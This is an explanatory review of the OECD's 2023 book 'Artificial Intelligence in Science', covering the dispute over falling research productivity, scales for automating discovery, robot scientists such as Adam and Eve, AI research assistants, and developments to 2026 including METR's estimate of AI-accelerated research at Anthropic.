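# The OECD's 2023 book "Artificial Intelligence in Science": its forecasts, disputes and policy advice

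## What is the book, and why did the OECD think research needed AI?

*Artificial Intelligence in Science* is a collection of 34 essays on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in research, with an overview chapter that sets out proposals for governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published it on 26 June 2023. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that compiles economic statistics and advises its member governments on policy. It had 38 members when the book came out, most of them rich democracies. Alistair Nolan, of the OECD's science and technology directorate, edited the book for the OECD and wrote the overview.

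The project began in late 2019, when the Fondation IPSEN, the foundation of the French drug company Ipsen, agreed with the OECD to help pay for work on AI and the productivity of science. Some scholars were arguing at the time that this productivity had stalled or was falling. Over 80 experts took part in a workshop on the subject from 29 October to 5 November 2021.

Many contributors had written their essays before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as the OECD and the foundation acknowledge in the preface. The contributors mostly had machine learning in mind, meaning software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning, its dominant form, passes the data through many layers of simple adjustable calculations. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a deep-learning system trained to predict text that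 can then answer questions, summarise documents and write code.

The essays fall into five parts: whether science is getting harder (eight essays), what AI does in science today (ten), the near future (eight), public policy (five) and developing countries (three). The Committee on Scientific and Technological Policy, on which the member governments sit, approved the executive summary and Nolan's overview in March 2023. A notice in the book leaves responsibility for the essays with their named authors and asks readers not to report them as the views of the organisation or its members (OECD, 2023). The notice mentions only Parts I to IV, probably by oversight. The fall in research productivity is therefore a finding of particular essayists rather than of the OECD, and the text that the committee approved is more guarded.

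The committee did endorse the claim, made in the OECD's executive summary, that speeding up research could be the most economically and socially valuable of all the uses of AI. In the overview of *Artificial intelligence in science*, Nolan argues that long-run productivity growth depends on innovation, which draws on basic research. He cites theoretical work suggesting that making research more productive raises growth more lastingly than automating factories, which may give only a one-time lift. He also points to gaps in knowledge. Some 55 million people live with dementia, the cause of Alzheimer's disease remains unknown, and the most recent class of antibiotics dates from 1987. Another reason was the worry that had prompted the project, that each new discovery costs more than the last.

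### What "research productivity" means

The modern form of that worry comes from a paper in economics. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begin with a relationship that many models of economic growth share:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate of some useful quantity (transistors on a chip, crop yields, a firm's sales) divided by the research effort that went into it, measured by the number of researchers.

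Bloom and colleagues measure the "effective" number of researchers, which Matt Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an essay that borrows their paper's title. They divide total spending on research and development (R&D) by a scientist's wage, which gives the number of scientists the money could hire if it all went on salaries. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on R&D in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The effective number is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, each year has 500 actual scientists, but those working in 2000 have four times as much to spend on their laboratories. So even when the effective number stays constant, scientists have more resources as the economy grows richer. Bloom and colleagues argue that these extra resources have not been enough to keep growth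 rates up.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but they estimate that it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Much of the controversy is about the numerator, which is a rate of *proportional* growth. Clancy illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research effort stayed roughly flat and yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That was 1.5% annual growth when yields were about 100 bushels, but only 1% by the time they neared 150. Bloom and colleagues would call this falling research productivity. Their critics reply that the same effort produced the same improvement every year, so raising yields did not get harder.

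Neither side is mistaken. Economists measure living standards in percentages, and the proportional measure is the relevant one if the aim is to keep incomes growing at 2% a year. But by that measure, researchers will seem to become less productive in any technology that improves in equal steps, and a reader who hears that "ideas are getting harder to find" may well imagine that the steps are shrinking.

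### What the evidence covers

Clancy finds surprisingly wide agreement about the data, given how much people argue over how to interpret it. On nearly every measure he reviews, progress at a constant percentage rate has required growing research effort. His second essay, *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?*, looks more closely at farming and again finds a slowdown. He concedes that yields don't capture many of the improvements. By 2014, nearly 90% of US corn carried a gene for resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate, which saves farmers work but doesn't necessarily raise yields. One study he cites put the value of such a trait at $5 to $17 an acre. Total factor productivity, which compares all of a sector's outputs with all of its inputs, captures more of these gains and also points to a slowdown. Part of the explanation may be specific to agriculture, where R&D stagnated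 through much of the late 20th century.

A more searching objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Nobody needed a faster horse once there were cars, and a researcher measuring horses would have recorded stagnation. Bloom and colleagues' answer is to use broader yardsticks, which should register a new technology whatever it is. In health they counted years of life saved, across successive waves of treatment from antibiotics to gene therapy. For companies they used sales, employment, sales per worker and market value, and for the whole US economy total factor productivity since the 1930s. Effort had to rise on these measures as well. (Jack Scannell's essay on drug research adds a case of its own.)

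Other researchers have tried to measure science more directly. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in the sciences went to work published in the preceding 20 years; the share is now closer to 50%. Recent papers have also received a falling share of all citations since the 1960s. In *Quantifying the "cognitive extent" of science and how it has changed*, written for the book, Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in samples of 10,000 phrases from paper titles to gauge how many different concepts scientists were working on. The count grew for most of the 20th century, but its growth slowed or stalled from 2004 to 2020. During that period, the count fell in medicine but still rose in physics, astronomy and biology.

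### Germany, China and Japan

In *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund tested whether the American result holds elsewhere. They studied individual firms because national totals can mislead. If an economy adds new industries, its total R&D spending rises even when existing industries spend the same as before, and the total will suggest a decline in research productivity that no single industry has experienced.

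For each firm, they divided growth in sales, employment, market value and sales per worker by the effective number of researchers. They averaged the figures over ten years to smooth out booms and recessions, then compared one decade with the next. Firms had to appear in the data for both decades, which cut the German sample from 64,902 firms, surveyed between 1992 and 2017, to 1,121. The Chinese sample, of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2001 and 2019, fell from 3,947 to 516. The remaining firms were also older by the end, and older firms tend to grow more slowly regardless of their research, so ageing may account for some of the measured fall.

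In Germany research productivity fell by 5.2% a year. A quantity that shrinks at that rate stands at 0.948 of its previous level after one year and at 0.948¹³, almost exactly half, after 13. Since growth is productivity multiplied by effort, halved productivity means that firms must double their effort every 13 years just to keep their growth rate where it was. The same sum for China gives far shorter periods:

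| Sample | Fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve | Yearly rise in effort needed for constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1992–2017 | 5.2% | 13 years | 5.5% |
| China, 2001–19 | 23.8% | 2.6 years | 31% |
| China, 2010–14 to 2015–19 | 7.3% | 9 years | 7.9% |

Most of the 23.8% fall reflects a rapid increase in researchers at these Chinese firms, from a low base, without a matching rise in the firms' growth rates. The effective number of researchers grew by 21.9% a year, which would have cut measured productivity by about 18% a year even if growth rates had not changed (1 divided by 1.219 is 0.82). The fall could therefore have happened without Chinese researchers becoming much worse at their work. Boeing and Hünermund suggest that China moved from copying foreign inventions, where early returns are high, towards the research frontier, and they regard the later 7.3%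 as closer to the German and American experience.

Even the lower rate is demanding. China's plan for 2021 to 2025 called for R&D spending to rise by at least 7% a year, slightly less than the growth needed in the last row of the table. A bigger budget may also mostly raise scientists' wages, if the supply of scientists barely grows in response.

Firms varied widely around these averages, and many, especially German ones, became more productive at research. Boeing and Hünermund name two weaknesses in the method. A firm can grow by taking customers from a rival, which makes its research look more productive than it is. It can also benefit from knowledge that others paid for, so if these spillovers slowed, the firm's own research would appear to become less productive.

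Tsutomu Miyagawa found in *Declining R&D efficiency* that productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing fell from 1.80% a year in the 2000s to 0.85% in 2010–18, while effective R&D rose. Patents per unit of effective R&D in 2006–15 were 56% of their level in the previous decade.

### The dissent

Two essays in the same part of the book challenge this view. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Henry Kressel accepts that transistors are near the physical limit of how small they can get. Features on a chip have shrunk from about 30 microns to about 5 nanometres, a new state-of-the-art plant costs more than $10 billion, and industry sources expect density to double over the next ten years instead of every two. But Kressel, who works at the investment firm Warburg Pincus, denies that this means computing is running out of ideas. Engineers now stack circuits in three dimensions, package memory closer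 to the processor, and replace copper links with optical ones. Chips also make up a shrinking share of a computing system's cost as software's share grows. Because systems range from phones to cloud data centres, he thinks no single measure of their progress is reliable.

This is a good argument against reading too much into transistor counts, but it weakens Bloom and colleagues' case less than it might seem to. Nolan presents them as inferring a decline in innovation from a slowing of Moore's law, whereas the estimate Clancy reports is that the doublings continued but required ever more research. Overturning that estimate would require a better measure of output and a comparison of that output with the research effort behind it. Kressel explains why a better measure is needed but gives no figures for research effort.

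Giovanni Abramo and Ciriaco D'Angelo do measure effort, and they find that productivity is rising. They object that the usual indicators of academic performance ignore what the research cost. Of two universities with the same budget, one might publish 100 papers that earn 1,000 citations and the other 200 that earn 1,500. The second would score lower on citations per paper, even though it produced more with the same money. Abramo and D'Angelo divide the citation-weighted value of each researcher's publications by the cost of the researcher's salary and other resources. They could do this for Italy because it keeps unusually good records of its academics. Between 2009–12 and 2013–16, the productivity of Italian science professors rose by 46.6%, with increases in 203 of 215 fields, even as the number of professors fell by over 10%.

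Abramo and D'Angelo credit competition. Italy had tied funding to performance, completed its first national research assessment in 2013, and set publication and citation thresholds for professorships. That explanation also weakens their finding, because academics whose careers depend on papers and citations will produce more of them, and the indicator cannot separate better science from efforts to meet the targets. Abramo and D'Angelo also measure output per euro, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure the *growth rate* of technology or the economy per researcher. Italian professors could publish far more per euro while growth per researcher fell.

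Clancy acknowledges weaknesses in his own case. All the studies rely on proxies, and it is unclear how anyone would count ideas directly. The proxies can change for reasons unrelated to new ideas. For example, profits rise when a firm enters a bigger market, and total factor productivity can fall because consumers spend more on services or workers move house less often. Even if the decline is real, it may not be because ideas are inherently harder to find. Companies have withdrawn from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and the pursuit of citations may favour safe projects. Falling research productivity also does not mean that technology has stopped advancing, since societies have responded by putting more people and money into research.

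### The argument since 2023

The strongest challenge came after the book. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) assembled 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms. Using patents as a proxy for ideas, they examined how much research it takes to produce an idea and how much growth an idea produces. Average patents per unit of R&D have risen, and a given percentage increase in R&D yields at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. The link between a firm's patenting and its labour productivity has also held fairly steady. The decline is in the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain.

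Boeing and Hünermund's figures cannot settle this, because they use sales and employment, which come after both steps. A 5.2% yearly fall in "research productivity" could mean that ideas had become scarce or that firms were growing more slowly for reasons unrelated to research. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can file more of them on less substantial inventions. Fort and colleagues partly answered that objection in an earlier version of their paper, which found little evidence of a long-run decline in high-quality patenting. But Miyagawa's patent figures for Japan point in the opposite direction, so the American result may not apply elsewhere.

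The difference matters in practice for AI because, if scarce ideas hold growth back, a large supply of artificial researchers is the obvious remedy. But *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, infers from Fort and colleagues that the constraint may be one that more researchers, human or artificial, would not ease. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the same dispute in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas "might just be harder to sell".

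The slowdown thesis still has plenty of support. Some of it, which Clancy also cites, comes from an index that rates a paper as disruptive when later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. By this measure, the typical paper and patent have become less disruptive over time. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends this result against the concern that works with no recorded references distort it. It also lists supporting studies, including one that found a decline in "creative destruction" using data on firms rather than citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) traces the patent finding back to a 2017 analysis of 2.9 million US patents. *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), a European Commission working paper by Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues, has a section titled "Why is science slowing down?"

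As of 2026, it seems fair to say that research effort has grown much faster than the economic growth it was meant to produce, and that economists no longer agree on why. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the rival explanations have drawn criticism, and identifies at least five measures of research productivity, which do not rise and fall together.

### Where AI was supposed to help

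Nolan's argument did not depend on settling the dispute, because AI might make research cheaper whether or not it had been getting more expensive. He lists eight explanations that scholars have offered for a slowdown and matches the book's essays on AI to six of them. The other two are friction between disciplines and the possibility that nature has a finite number of laws, each of which scientists can discover only once.

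Experiments are the clearest case. In chemistry and materials science, the expense often lies in testing huge numbers of candidates by trial and error. Software can pick out the promising candidates, and robots can test them. Nolan cites a laboratory robot that performs 100,000 experiments a year and gets through five years' worth in two weeks. He also expects cheaper experiments to change what scientists attempt, since a failure matters less when many other trials are running alongside it. However, AI will not make the next large particle collider, which may cost €21 billion, cheap to build.

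Reading is another bottleneck. By one estimate, the average scientist reads about 250 papers a year, while researchers published about 100,000 on COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic. At that pace, one person would need 400 years to read them all. Software that can search, summarise and connect papers would help with what economists call the burden of knowledge, the growing amount newcomers must learn before they can contribute. The OECD's *Accelerating science could be the most valuable use of AI*, a later blog post on the book, gives an example from NASA, which needed solar panels that would fold compactly on a spacecraft. A computer-aided search for links between unconnected fields led it to origami.

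Finally, AI might shorten whole projects. Nolan thought that AI research assistants could save scientists a great deal of time, though he did not estimate how much. He also thought that companies might fund a basic science project if it took two years instead of ten. They have retreated from basic science partly because its results arrive too late for their investors.

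## How did the book expect discovery to be automated, and how have its forecasts fared?

The book describes the future of automated discovery in a few essays rather than in a formal scenario exercise. Most of these essays are by people who were building the systems they described. Ross King, of the University of Cambridge and Chalmers University in Sweden, co-wrote two of the most detailed. One proposes a scale for measuring how much of science has been automated, and the other describes laboratory robots that King's teams had built. In a third essay, two staff members of the American research organisation Ought imagine scientists directing many AI assistants.

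### A scale from Zero to Five

In *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, King and Hector Zenil adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from an ordinary car at Zero to one that never needs a driver at Five. Their own levels rise as scientists hand over more of the work:

| Level | What machines do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Most science before computers |
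| One | Calculate or process data for a problem that scientists have fully described | Software that finds planets in data from the Kepler space telescope |
| Two | Carry out one important part of discovery without help | Weather forecasting, in which sensors feed a model that people designed |
| Three | Choose or generate a model, from hypotheses and solutions that people supply | AutoML, software that automates the design of machine-learning models |
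| Four | Generate and explore hypotheses, from starting information that people supply | Robot scientists |
| Five | Everything | None yet |

King and Zenil also report a forecast from the first workshop on the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the Alan Turing Institute in London organised in 2020. The challenge is to build, by 2050, an AI system that makes Nobel-quality discoveries with high autonomy. Participants expected Levels Two and Three to be in widespread use within five years of the workshop (by 2025), Level Four in 10 to 15 years (2030–35) and Level Five in 20 to 30 years (2040–50).

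These dates are hard to check because the levels are unclear. King and Zenil suggest that Level One may have begun with the first theorem provers, programs from the 1950s and 1960s that derived mathematical proofs. They then write that theorem proving may belong to Level Three, and they illustrate Level Four with a theorem prover that keeps producing new theorems unaided. They also call Level One "perhaps the state of the art today" while placing robot scientists at Level Four. They may have meant ordinary laboratories in the first case and the best machines in the second. If so, the forecast should be judged by ordinary laboratories, since it concerns widespread use. Even on this reading, placing robot scientists at Level Four conflicts with another part of the essay. A Level Four system has to generate its own hypotheses, but King and Zenil write that the best AI of the day could not define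 its own hypothesis space.

### Would science go the way of chess?

King and Zenil thought the future of science lay in closed-loop automation, in which a machine forms a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to plan the next round. Their main evidence that this was feasible came from games. Chess programs played poorly at first but later beat the world champion. King and Zenil expected AI to follow the same path in science, from simple experiments to the work of an average scientist and eventually to that of a Newton or a Darwin.

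The book gave several reasons why science should suit AI. Like chess and Go, science is abstract and limited in scope, so a system that studies yeast doesn't need to know about politics. Nature is also "honest", in that the physical world does not try to deceive experimenters, whereas AI in business or war has to deal with people who do. And once engineers have built one robot scientist, they could quickly build thousands or even millions.

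The comparison with games works for only part of science. In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, including King, observe that AI tends to succeed where there are clear performance criteria and plenty of training data. Predicting an experiment's result meets the first condition, since the prediction turns out right or wrong, but choosing a question worth asking does not. King and Zenil themselves note that scientists have no agreed way to judge how original or relevant a discovery is. Data can also be scarce, because a biology experiment may take days, while a computer can play a game of chess in seconds. Mathematics is closer to chess, because software can check a proof. The analogy is therefore a much stronger reason to expect rapid progress in fitting models and screening compounds than to expect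 an AI that could make discoveries like Darwin's.

The other arguments also need qualifying. There may be no deception in nature, but AI can introduce falsehoods. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that research systems based on language models can invent references and produce plausible hypotheses that no experiment supports. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but laboratories are expensive. Soufi (2025), in *Ginkgo Joins Genesis Project to Build a $47 Million Autonomous Robot Lab*, reports that the American company Ginkgo Bioworks will receive $47 million to build a single automated microbiology facility at a US national laboratory.

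King was still making the comparison with chess in April 2026, in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). He said he did not know whether a machine could be a genius at physics while knowing nothing else, as chess programs are at chess. He also said that human intuition on such questions is poor, and that he had not expected large language models to work as well as they do.

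### Adam, Eve and Genesis

King wrote his other essay, on how a closed loop works in a laboratory, with O. Peter of the drug company Idorsia and P. Courtney of the firm tec-connection. Their first example is Adam, which King's team built to study yeast. Biologists knew from their effects that certain enzymes existed in yeast, but not which genes encoded them.

Adam started from existing knowledge of yeast biology, expressed in formal logic, and formed hypotheses about which gene might encode a missing enzyme. It then chose experiments that would distinguish between the rival hypotheses quickly and cheaply. Robots grew the selected yeast strains under the selected conditions. Adam compared their growth with what each hypothesis predicted, revised the probability of each one, and repeated the process.

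King, Peter and Courtney report that Adam started over 100 new experiments a day, each of which ran for many days. It took an optical reading of each experiment every 20 minutes, or 72 a day, so about 140 experiments running at once could produce the 10,000 daily measurements they cite. Technicians only had to add supplies and remove waste. In 2009 Adam became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, and the team confirmed its findings by hand.

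The second robot, Eve, looked for drugs, and it worked in three modes:

1. In library screening, Eve tested every compound in a collection. This is how drug companies usually screen, and it is slow because nothing learned from one compound affects the choice of the next.
2. In confirmation, Eve repeated the tests on promising compounds to weed out false positives.
3. In the last mode, Eve learned a mathematical function that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It used the function to choose new compounds, tested them, and improved the function with the results.

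King, Peter and Courtney calculated that this selective approach is usually better than mass screening because it takes less time and uses fewer compounds. Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an antimicrobial common in toothpaste, inhibits an essential mechanism in two malaria parasites. This laboratory result is a long way from a new medicine.

Adam tested explanations, while Eve searched for the compounds that scored best on a test people had chosen. King told Robohub that most automated systems today resemble Eve, and that finding a better battery material, for example, is useful but "not necessarily science".

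Genesis, the third robot, was to return to explanation on a much larger scale. King, Peter and Courtney planned to equip it with 10,000 miniature fermenters, vessels in which researchers can control how fast microorganisms grow. A traditional laboratory has about ten. Each of Genesis's fermenters would run a separately designed experiment every day. The aim was to understand a yeast cell completely.

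The machine has turned out smaller and slower to arrive. Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024), in *Genesis*, describe 1,000 vessels. They wrote that "when complete" the robot would run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, and they hoped to show that it could investigate an area of science faster and more cheaply than people can. King mentioned no such result in his 2026 interview. He said that his group was still trying to scale up its experiments, and that funders preferred practical work on human cells to basic research on yeast. (The US government's Genesis Mission, which is connected with Ginkgo's new facility, is a separate programme.)

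### Self-driving laboratories in 2026

Other laboratories have moved faster. King, Peter and Courtney had described "cloud labs", automated facilities that customers operate remotely, and thought they might let drug companies do without their own laboratories. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, reports that a language model has operated such a lab. GPT-5 analysed data, generated hypotheses and sent experimental designs to the robots in Ginkgo's cloud lab. At 100 experiments a day, Adam would have needed almost a year to start 36,000, though the two kinds of experiment are hardly comparable.

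Laboratory robots still have difficulty handling objects. In the OECD book, King, Peter and Courtney complained that laboratories were using industrial arms designed to lift 5 kg to move tubes weighing 50 g, and that robotic grippers were clumsy. Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab* describes a San Francisco laboratory where the company Medra runs about a hundred robotic arms, each beside a different instrument. Medra's founder was proud that one robot had learned to open and close a glass door.

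It is less clear how many of these systems really close the loop. The most sceptical count, an August 2026 survey called *Autonomous Research Agents*, lists nine systems that feed their results into the next step. In seven, the feedback is mechanical, such as rerunning a program in response to a score, and the evidence for an eighth comes solely from its developers. The only one with outside validation is CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that predates today's language models. Most of the runnable systems in the survey do machine-learning research on computers, so the survey is a poor guide to robotic laboratories.

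*Embodied Science* (2026) identifies a split between systems that reason well but have no laboratory and robotic laboratories that follow narrow procedures. Its test for long-term autonomy requires a system to keep completing full cycles over a long period, even as instruments drift and errors build up, which most demonstrations could not do.

Researchers have also proposed new autonomy scales, which has made comparisons harder. King's 2026 survey includes its own scale, and Takahashi's *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* uses seven levels. Le Houx's *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) presents a scale designed for large shared facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) ranks systems by the widest feedback loop they can complete without human help.

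Consider a self-driving laboratory that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on a problem people have given it. One example is A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials and which Le Houx places at the top of his scale. The definitions in the other works put a laboratory of this kind at quite different levels:

| Scale | Range | Level of such a laboratory | What a higher level would add |
|---|---|---|---|
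| King and Zenil | Zero–Five | Four | Working without any human input |
| King | 0–5 | 3 | Setting its own questions, and at Level 5 inventing concepts and methods |
| Le Houx | 0–5 | 5 | No higher level |
| *Autonomous Research Agents* | L0–L4 | L4 | No higher level |
| *Molecular LLM Agents* | L1–L4 | L3 | Control of the research agenda |

A headline about a "Level 5" laboratory therefore means little unless the reader knows whose scale it uses. King's revision is the most informative because it moves the kind of machine he pioneered down a level and reserves the upper levels for systems that choose what to study.

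On the original scale, the first part of the workshop's forecast has mostly come true. King writes that AI is now embedded in science but that most systems automate a single task, which is roughly what Level Two means. I would be wary of saying the same about Level Three. Progress is also uneven. Le Houx reports that busy shared facilities still rely mainly on fixed scripts, which keep collecting data after a sample has degraded. Level Four machines exist, but the workshop forecast that they would be widespread only by 2030–35. Level Five may never reach some places. Le Houx considers full autonomy an unacceptable risk at shared facilities, where failures are expensive and every visiting team brings a different experiment.

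King now says that progress towards the Nobel Turing Challenge is "ahead of schedule". In April he recalled that around the time of the pandemic he had thought its chances were falling, and that language models then made success much more likely. He and Zenil had listed four abilities that a Nobel-level machine would need: choosing research goals strategically, forming hypotheses beyond a restricted area, designing new kinds of experiment, and recognising an important discovery and explaining it to people. But King concedes in his 2026 survey that today's systems rarely invent experimental techniques or decide for themselves which problems matter.

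### A staff of AI assistants

Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought expected change to come through reading and reasoning rather than robotics. Their essay describes Elicit, a research assistant they built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Their central idea was to break a literature review into small tasks and give each to a model suited to it.

When a researcher asks, for example, how creatine affects cognition, Elicit searches a database for papers related in meaning to the question, even if they use different words. A language model condenses each abstract into a one-sentence answer. Other steps identify randomised trials and extract details such as the sample size, treatment and outcome. The researcher can then mark the most useful papers, and Elicit follows their citations backwards and forwards to find more. Byun and Stuhlmüller preferred this to asking GPT-3 directly,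 because GPT-3 gave coherent answers without sources and sometimes made things up. Separate steps let a user see where an answer came from.

Byun and Stuhlmüller then extended the idea ten years ahead, to about 2032. A researcher might start up a "laboratory" of assistants, some doing the work of interns and others knowing more than the researcher does. Some assistants would divide the work and delegate parts of it, and others would check the results. The researcher would stay "in the architect's seat", able to inspect any subtask. But they cautioned that, as of early 2022, there was no guarantee that language models would help much with research.

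The division of labour arrived years earlier than forecast. King's survey describes research agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out work in many steps. Their components specialise in planning, literature search, coding, analysis and criticism. In Co-Scientist, several agents propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Robin combines literature-search agents with data-analysis agents and revises its hypotheses when results come back, but people still do much of the laboratory work. The AI Scientist takes a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper and a simulated peer review. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes agents that conducted psychology studies with human participants from start to finish.

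Researchers have delegated work to AI faster than they have developed ways to check it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but finds that evidence of a full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". *AutoResearch AI* (2026) treats no current system as a robust example of fully autonomous science, and lists validating and rejecting results among the unsolved problems. Byun and Stuhlmüller had warned that if models became good enough to speed up writing but not to weigh evidence, academic competition would reward people who used them to publish poor work.

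Zenil has also moved away from treating full automation as the obvious goal. In the journal version of his paper with King and others, published in February 2026, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026) write that AI is close to completing the scientific cycle with little human help, but that people still curate the data and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation. They propose "graded autonomy", in which machines run the cycle at their own speed while people set the priorities and can verify the mechanisms behind a result. How much control people give up would depend on the field.

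They worry that AI will find results that work but that nobody understands, and that models trained on one another's output will amplify mistakes. Zenil's public comments have been bolder. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026) quotes him predicting systems that do science "without a scientist in the loop", although the article presents collaboration between people and machines as the most realistic outcome.

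### AI research on AI

The book says much less about whether AI could speed up research on AI itself. The closest topic in its overview is automated machine learning (AutoML). King and Zenil considered AutoML to be at an early stage, and it covers only a small part of a developer's work, since people still choose the problem and the data.

By late 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up research much more broadly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing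 power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covers only well-defined tasks. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative on the grounds that it could help competitors, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

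King and Zenil associated great acceleration with Level Four of the book's scale, where machines need almost no human help, and Takahashi likewise assumes that AI is useful in proportion to the human work it removes. But METR's estimate suggests that AI has made Anthropic's researchers considerably faster even though they still direct the work, and even a smaller speed-up would count against this assumption behind the scale. METR measured the pace of progress rather than progress per researcher, so its figure is not research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

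## Where did the contributors disagree about what AI could do?

The contributors seldom reply to one another, so readers have to compare the essays to find their disagreements. The essays also date from different times in a fast-changing field. Byun and Stuhlmüller describe language models as of early 2022, while King and Zenil mention ChatGPT and so must have revised their essay after its release in November 2022.

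### Can AI learn to reason from data alone?

King and Zenil expected machines to take over much of scientific discovery, but they did not think deep learning would be enough. Adam, King's yeast robot, had instead reasoned from facts written in formal logic. Their essay *Artificial intelligence in scientific discovery* contrasts statistical machine learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, with model-driven AI, which works from an explicit model of causes and effects. They point out that science often has little data, and that Newton and others needed relatively few observations to arrive at a theory of gravity. For the same reason, they would judge a self-driving car by how few miles it needs to learn not to hit pedestrians, rather than by how many millions it has driven.

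They also object that a trained network is a black box. The numbers inside it do not correspond to quantities in the system it models, so it may predict what a drug does without helping anyone understand how the drug works. It may also have learned the wrong thing. Changing a single pixel can make an image classifier mislabel a picture with high confidence, and reflected light can make it mistake a school bus for a fire engine. Developers can add altered pictures to the training data, but there are far too many possible alterations to cover them all.

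In their boldest argument, King and Zenil conclude that a neural network cannot learn to add from examples alone, because there are infinitely many sums and no training set can contain them all. They say it needs a "symbolic engine" like the one in a calculator. They attribute GPT-3's success on two- and three-digit sums to its having seen those exact sums before, and they call ChatGPT and similar systems "giant lookup tables".

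This argument would also imply that children can't learn to add, since they too see only a finite number of sums. They learn because they pick up a procedure that works on numbers they have never seen. Whether a network can do the same has to be tested by experiment, and can't be inferred from the fact that there are infinitely many sums. The single-pixel errors are better evidence, because they show networks failing on cases that people find easy.

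Dunietz, in *Machine reading*, was similarly sceptical about software that reads scientific papers. Drawing on a psychological theory of how people understand text, Dunietz distinguished three levels of comprehension and compared how well software performed at each:

| Level | What the reader has grasped | Example of a task | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface structure | Which words and phrases occur | Flagging the names of chemicals | Scores of about 70–90% |
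| Textbase | What each sentence asserts | Finding passages that answer a scientific question | Scores of about 25–65% |
| Situation model | How the assertions fit together, and with knowledge the text leaves out | Proposing a new experiment | "Far out of reach" |

Even shallow methods could be useful. In one study that Dunietz describes, software learned from the materials-science literature which words appear in similar contexts, then looked for chemical formulas that appeared in contexts like those of the word "thermoelectric". When the researchers gave it only papers published up to 2009, the materials it picked were much more likely than random ones to be studied as thermoelectrics later. But someone had to think of asking about thermoelectrics, and others had to decide which suggestions were worth testing.

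The two essays proposed different remedies. King and Zenil wanted more work on symbols and rules. Dunietz was wary of this because formal symbols tend to divide the world too rigidly. He thought understanding was more likely to come from systems that carry out tasks with people in a real or simulated physical environment. But he admitted that AI had often solved apparently demanding tasks with surprisingly shallow techniques.

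Byun and Stuhlmüller had seen language models improve with size, and they expected the improvement to continue. They gave two models some definitions, each followed by the word it defined, and then the phrase "a person or thing that precipitates an event or change". GPT-2, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, continued with nonsense ("A firestorm later"). GPT-3, with 175 billion, continued with "Catalyst". They also cite a scaling law, which says that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its size, training data and computing power grow, as long as none of the three is a bottleneck. But the law only covers text prediction, so they still had doubts about how much the models would help with research.

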